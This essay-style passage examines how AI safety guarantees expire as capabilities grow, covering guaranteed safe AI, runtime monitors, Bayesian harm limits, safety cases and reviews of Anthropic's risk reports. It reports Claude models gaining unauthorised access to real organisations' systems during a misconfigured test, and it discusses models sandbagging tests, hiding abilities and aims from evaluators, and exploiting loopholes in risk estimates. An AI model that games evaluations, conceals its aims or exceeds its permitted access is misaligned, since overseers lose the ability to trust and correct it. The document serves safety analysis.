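AI developers need the same procedure on a much shorter timescale. Suppose a company's safeguards are adequate for models that can complete hacking tasks of up to 16 hours, measured by how long an expert would need. Its current model can complete 2-hour tasks, and this length doubles every four months, so its models will reach the limit in a year. If better safeguards take five months to build and test, the guarantee should expire after seven months. If the length doubles every two months instead, the guarantee should expire after one month.

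A developer can also use operating data to update its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated context. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, asks developers to define measurements that would show whether a claim in the safety case has become false. Developers can then link an unexpected result to a particular claim instead of only listing it as an incident.

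Suppose a developer claims that its filter misses at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. Each week, reviewers examine 2,000 such requests and expect to find at most two misses on average. If the miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, they will find six or more in about 1.7% of weeks, so six misses is a reasonable trigger. Even so, weekly checks would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. When the trigger is reached, the developer could temporarily limit access to the riskiest features and review a larger sample, and withdraw the claim only if that sample confirms the problem.

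Relying on operating data can also repeat TEPCO's mistake. A year without a serious attack shows little about an attacker who has just gained access to a better model. The record also covers only requests that reviewers recognised as dangerous.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated company networks show how quickly such a bound can move. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the hardest network. But on 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that these two successors had beaten that network without help in every completed run.

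The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the results do not show that they could break into a well-defended company. But a developer who had relied on the claim that no model could beat this network would have had to withdraw that claim within months.

The success rate on the hardest test gave no gradual warning: one model never succeeded, and its successors succeeded in every completed run. A developer who sets a trigger at, say, 20% success might never see a result between 0 and 20%. A better trigger would use results on easier tests, or how far a model gets before it fails. It should also apply before the developer releases the next model, because even if a model fails every run, that result applies only to the model tested.

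Once models beat the hardest network every time, the test can't measure further improvement, just as a flood gauge can't measure water above its top mark. Testers need to have a harder test ready before that happens. Until they do, the developer knows only that the old bound is too low, and should choose interim safeguards without assuming that the new models can do no more than the test measures.

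## Judging a guarantee for advanced AI

A test that models can outgrow within months is a poor basis for a lasting guarantee, so some researchers want developers to prove that their systems are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

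### The parts of guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI combines a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it fails to. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each plan or design it produces before anyone uses it.

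Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. These are examples from near the two ends of each scale:

| Component | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator learned from data that nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | The impressions of a panel of judges | Formal rules covering a wide range of harms |
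| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest that the world model instead contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check all of them.

Suppose the hospital delivery robot needs one second to stop. A model that only sets an upper limit of 2 metres per second on how fast people move is much more likely to be right than one that predicts exactly where each person will walk, which is sure to be wrong sometimes. The robot can rely on the speed limit by staying at least 2 metres plus its own stopping distance away from everyone.

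The proposal also covers what happens when the world model is wrong. A runtime monitor checks for signs of this, and a trustworthy backup system brings everything to a safe state. In the paper's driverless-car example, the main system must meet a full specification in a listed set of scenarios. Outside those scenarios, the backup maintains a smaller core of safety rules, using its own world model with weaker assumptions about the road. Developers can also limit each deployment to a fixed period, after which the system stops unless somebody has verified it again.

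The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, has a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. It has funded work on a language for writing world models that can express sets of possible behaviours as well as probabilities. Such a language makes assumptions easier to state and check, but someone still has to find out whether they are true.

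### How quickly confidence falls

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple estimate of what a proof is worth when its world model may be wrong. If the chance of a model error is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the system will meet its specification for $n$ steps with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

| Chance of a model error per step | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
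|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% |

An agent that takes one step a second reaches 10,000 steps in less than three hours. If the chance of error is 1 in 10,000 per step, the proof by then supports only 37% confidence that no error has occurred.

The system may still be much safer than that, because a world model can be wrong about something harmless. The chance of at least one model error in 10,000 steps is 63%. If the monitor and the backup prevent harm in 99 of every 100 such cases, the chance of harm is about 0.6%. So the probability of failure given exceedance matters as much here as it did for sea walls.

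Short deployments help less than the table suggests. Confidence is 99% for one deployment of 100 steps, but it drops back to 37% over 100 such deployments in a row. Renewal helps only if the reviewers use the latest observations to find and correct errors in the world model, rather than repeating the same proof with the same model.

The error rate may also rise during use. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create situations nobody has seen before. A system that searches for the best plan can raise the error rate further. Suppose one plan in 10,000 passes the verifier only because of a mistake in the world model, and such plans also look the most profitable. A system that compares 100,000 plans will probably choose one of these flawed plans.

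### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that a proof covers only a symbolic description of the world, and that nobody can describe the physical and social world precisely enough. Driverless cars have no proof that they will never crash, despite years of heavy investment. Critics also think predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body in far more detail than anyone can measure.

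Supporters reply that a world model has to be sound but does not have to be exact. Everything it rules out must be impossible, but it may leave a wide range of possibilities open. An example is the screening of DNA orders, one of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. One supporter suggests refusing to make any DNA sequence that encodes a protein that could help a virus enter a human cell. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies, but nobody would have to simulate a disease to apply it.

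This meets the demand for exactness but leaves a large exceedance term. A gene for a toxin can do harm without any virus entering a cell, and so can a disease that attacks crops. Each danger could have its own check, but no proof shows that the list of dangers is complete. The guarantee for the imaginary sea wall had the same kind of omission, because it didn't account for the ship that struck the wall.

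Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might carry out. A system's ability to predict also does not give humans a model they can audit, and some accidents happen because a system predicts badly.

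Other critics accept that sound models exist but doubt that they are useful. If the robot's makers allow for someone sprinting at 8 metres per second, the robot has to keep 8 metres away from everyone and can never enter a busy corridor.

Supporters name electricity grids as a field where the science is good enough. But in the Spanish blackout, the operator poorly understood how the companies running the power stations would behave, even though the physics was well understood. Its calculations assumed that every station would absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. A sound model would have allowed for each station absorbing anything from nothing to that amount. With such a model, the operator would probably have had to pay for more stations or admit that it could not guarantee a stable voltage.

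### Does a real guarantee make monitoring pointless?

One critic thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be entirely pointless if developers really had a guarantee. This would be true only of an unconditional guarantee, because a conditional one doesn't cover events outside its bounds, and a monitor helps with those.

Suppose a system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a year inside its bounds. The environment leaves those bounds with a chance of 1 in 100 a year, and the system then fails half the time. A proof removes the failures inside the bounds, while a monitor with a backup reduces the failures outside from one half to one in twenty:

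| Protection | Failures in 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Proof only | 50 |
| Monitor and backup only | 15 |
| Both | 5 |

With these invented numbers, a developer who can add only one protection should choose the monitor. Adding the proof afterwards is still useful because it removes two-thirds of the remaining failures. The proof would come first for a system that often fails inside its bounds.

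Supporters also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. People can then measure them, monitor them or object to them. But an assumption that fails every year is still worse than one that fails once a century, even if only the first is written down.

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described proofs about even simple software as a heavy burden on highly specialised people. Claude's 2026 proofs about 123 software libraries are strong evidence that the verifier will not be the main obstacle. They are much weaker evidence about world models, because there is no published specification of a hospital corridor to model, as there is for a processor's instructions.

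Supporters concede that their approach does not suit chatbots, since nobody can formally specify harm in open-ended conversation. Critics find this frustrating because supporters usually cite general-purpose AI to show that guarantees are urgent, but cite closed, well-understood settings to show that they are feasible. A power-grid controller with a proven safety guarantee could still be well worth having, but it would reduce the risk from general-purpose models only indirectly, for example by leaving an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit.

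### A limit on harm from many theories

A single world model may simply be wrong. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore study a system that considers many theories of how the world works and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. Before the agent acts, the system does the following:

1. It ranks the theories from most to least probable.
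2. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It calculates the chance of harm under each theory it has kept, and takes the highest.
4. It rejects the action if this chance is above a set limit.

Here is an example with four theories:

| Theory | Current probability | Share in step 2 | Chance of harm |
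|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 90% |

If $\alpha$ is 5%, the system keeps A, B and C and estimates the chance of harm at 20%. If $\alpha$ is 10%, it drops C and the estimate falls to 1%. If $\alpha$ is 1%, it keeps D as well and the estimate is 90%. The probability-weighted average is about 4%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm, at every step and with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, provided that

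$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory}),$$

where the last term is the probability that the true theory had at the start. Their proof does not require the observations to be independent or the conditions to stay the same. But the setting has to be very cautious. If the true theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,000, then 95% confidence needs an $\alpha$ below 1 in 20,000. The system would then keep theory D and probably refuse the action.

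The paper's experiment shows the same difficulty. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. The system rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was very small. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rarely rejected any, and the agent often caused an explosion. For actions with a 50% chance of harm, the estimate was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large.

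A limit on the risk of each action can also permit a large total risk. The researchers tested a version that knew the true theory, and it still had many explosions when it allowed a 10% chance of harm per action. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

The guarantee needs the true theory to be among the hypotheses, as it always was in the experiment. Let $m$ be the chance that the true theory is missing, or started with too little probability. If the system approves $n$ actions and its limit for each is $C$, then

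$$P(\text{harm}) \le nC + \delta + m.$$

With 100 actions, a limit of 1 in 10,000, a $\delta$ of 1% and an $m$ of 10%, the total is 12%, and 10 of those 12 percentage points come from $m$. The theorem does not constrain $m$. More data cannot make up for a missing theory, because updating only moves probability between theories already included. TEPCO's tsunami simulations had this problem, because they left out an earthquake source and taking the highest simulated wave could not correct for that.

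If the data are independent and the true theory is missing, the probabilities move towards the theories whose predictions are, on average, closest to those of the true theory. Such a theory may predict ordinary days very well and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster. A monitor could raise an alarm when even the best theory predicts poorly, but it would have little to detect before the first disaster.

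Bengio and colleagues present the method as a starting point and list several open problems. Nobody yet knows how to compute the probabilities efficiently for a realistic set of theories, or how to correct for errors in the estimates. The agent might also learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

### What safety cases assume

Developers of the most capable AI systems mostly base their safety arguments on tests and safeguards instead of proofs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what a full safety case for such a system would contain: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

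The sketch handles one bound well. Its safety case is that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even allowing for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software. Once the model's abilities exceed this allowance, the developer must prepare a new safety case. This works only if the developer can still withdraw the model, which is impossible after publishing the weights.

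The sketch's objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. By the rule for failure-free records, showing this directly would take about 30 million years without such an event. The argument therefore has to rely on the model's inability to do harm, and on tests that reveal everything it can do.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for advanced AI focus too much on tests just before release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it stayed in the air during tests. They want developers to record each hazard from the start, state what risk remains after each safety measure, and name someone responsible for accepting it. Otherwise a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms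 a decision already made.

This would help with a problem at TEPCO, where the people who understood the hazard could not order changes. But a record of careful decisions does not show that the remaining risk is small. In the York researchers' example, a developer reduces the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon, then accepts the remaining risk. The example gives no figure for that risk, so a reader cannot judge whether accepting it was reasonable.

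In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman, Rogero and Brewer review five developers' safety policies dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They ask for figures for the chance that a developer fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, fails to detect it, or cannot protect against it adequately, and for the risk that remains after all protections.

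Even fairly good answers could leave a large total risk. If the first two chances of failure are 5% each, the third is 10%, and they are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 19%.

Collman and colleagues also object that the policies treat a model's test results as the limit of its ability. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it, or the model may have deliberately performed badly. They also criticise Anthropic for leaving highly persuasive AI out of its commitments, which Anthropic justified by saying that nobody understood the risk well enough. In the notation of $w$ and $W$, a poorly understood danger should be included in the calculation because it is a reason to expect exceedances.

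The three believe that superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster, so they expect honest figures to be alarming. Their request for figures is reasonable even if one does not share that belief. But figures do not guarantee action, as TEPCO's response to its own tsunami probabilities showed.

### Assumptions that failed unnoticed

Two disclosures from 2026 show how an assumption about safeguards or surroundings can be false for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, so any safety argument that relied on the classifiers did not cover those conversations. The 133 million figure counts the chats that ran without the classifiers and does not show how many, if any, led to harm.

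The other assumption was that certain tests were sealed off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The same partner had built all four tests.

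Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts that later turned out to contain a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Its first count therefore depended on its assumption about which transcripts to search.

### Low risk because of limited abilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed public arguments that a developer's models are safe enough. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low, up from "very low" in February.

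METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's argument "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

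The failure-probability formula shows why the reason for a low rating matters:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm if abilities are limited}) + P(\text{abilities are greater}) \times P(\text{harm if they are}).$$

Limited abilities keep the first term small. The last factor depends on alignment and safeguards, the parts METR found less convincing. Unlike a 1,000-year flood, greater abilities are not a rare event, because developers are trying to make their models more capable. A guarantee based on limited abilities should therefore have an early expiry date.

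METR had relied on the same reason a year earlier. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of what those models could not do.

Reviewers may not be able to tell whether a model has passed a limit, even months later. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. An earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), had found that Anthropic's February argument did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because AI could speed up research substantially before automating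 it completely.

Outsiders can only partly check these judgements. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors. That concern is legitimate, but readers now have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, some of which METR itself found ambiguous.

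### Questions to put to a guarantee

The same questions apply to a sea wall, a proof about software and a developer's risk report. Here they are with answers for Anthropic's August argument about misalignment:

| Question | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|
| What does it promise, and for which system? | A low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, for models up to 15 July 2026 |
| What must be true for it to hold? | Eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the list of threats is sufficient |
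| What is the evidence? | Experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and tests of the current models |
| Could one cause defeat several protections? | Yes: a model that recognises tests could hide both its abilities and its aims |
| What happens if an assumption fails? | Safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to if it is unknown and pervasive |
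| Who would notice, and when? | Automated monitors review activity after it happens; METR suspects they are weaker than the public evidence suggests |
| What could still stop the harm? | Isolated test environments, blocking classifiers, reviews of code changes and security for the model's weights |
| When should it lapse? | When a more capable model arrives, since Anthropic warns that abilities may change suddenly with scale |
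| Can an outsider check it? | Partly: METR's October review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication |

Anthropic considers what happens if its assumptions fail, an analysis that many guarantees don't include. But its safeguards are least certain to work in the worst case, when a model is misaligned in nearly everything it does and nobody knows.

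Suppose there is a 1% chance of such misalignment, a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and would try to, and the safeguards fail 40% of the time. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.4%. To reduce it to 0.1%, a developer could cut the chance of misalignment to 0.25% or the safeguards' failure rate to 10%. The failure rate is easier to measure, because testers can act as a misaligned model and try to get past the safeguards. They get much less evidence about the chance of misalignment if the model hides its aims.
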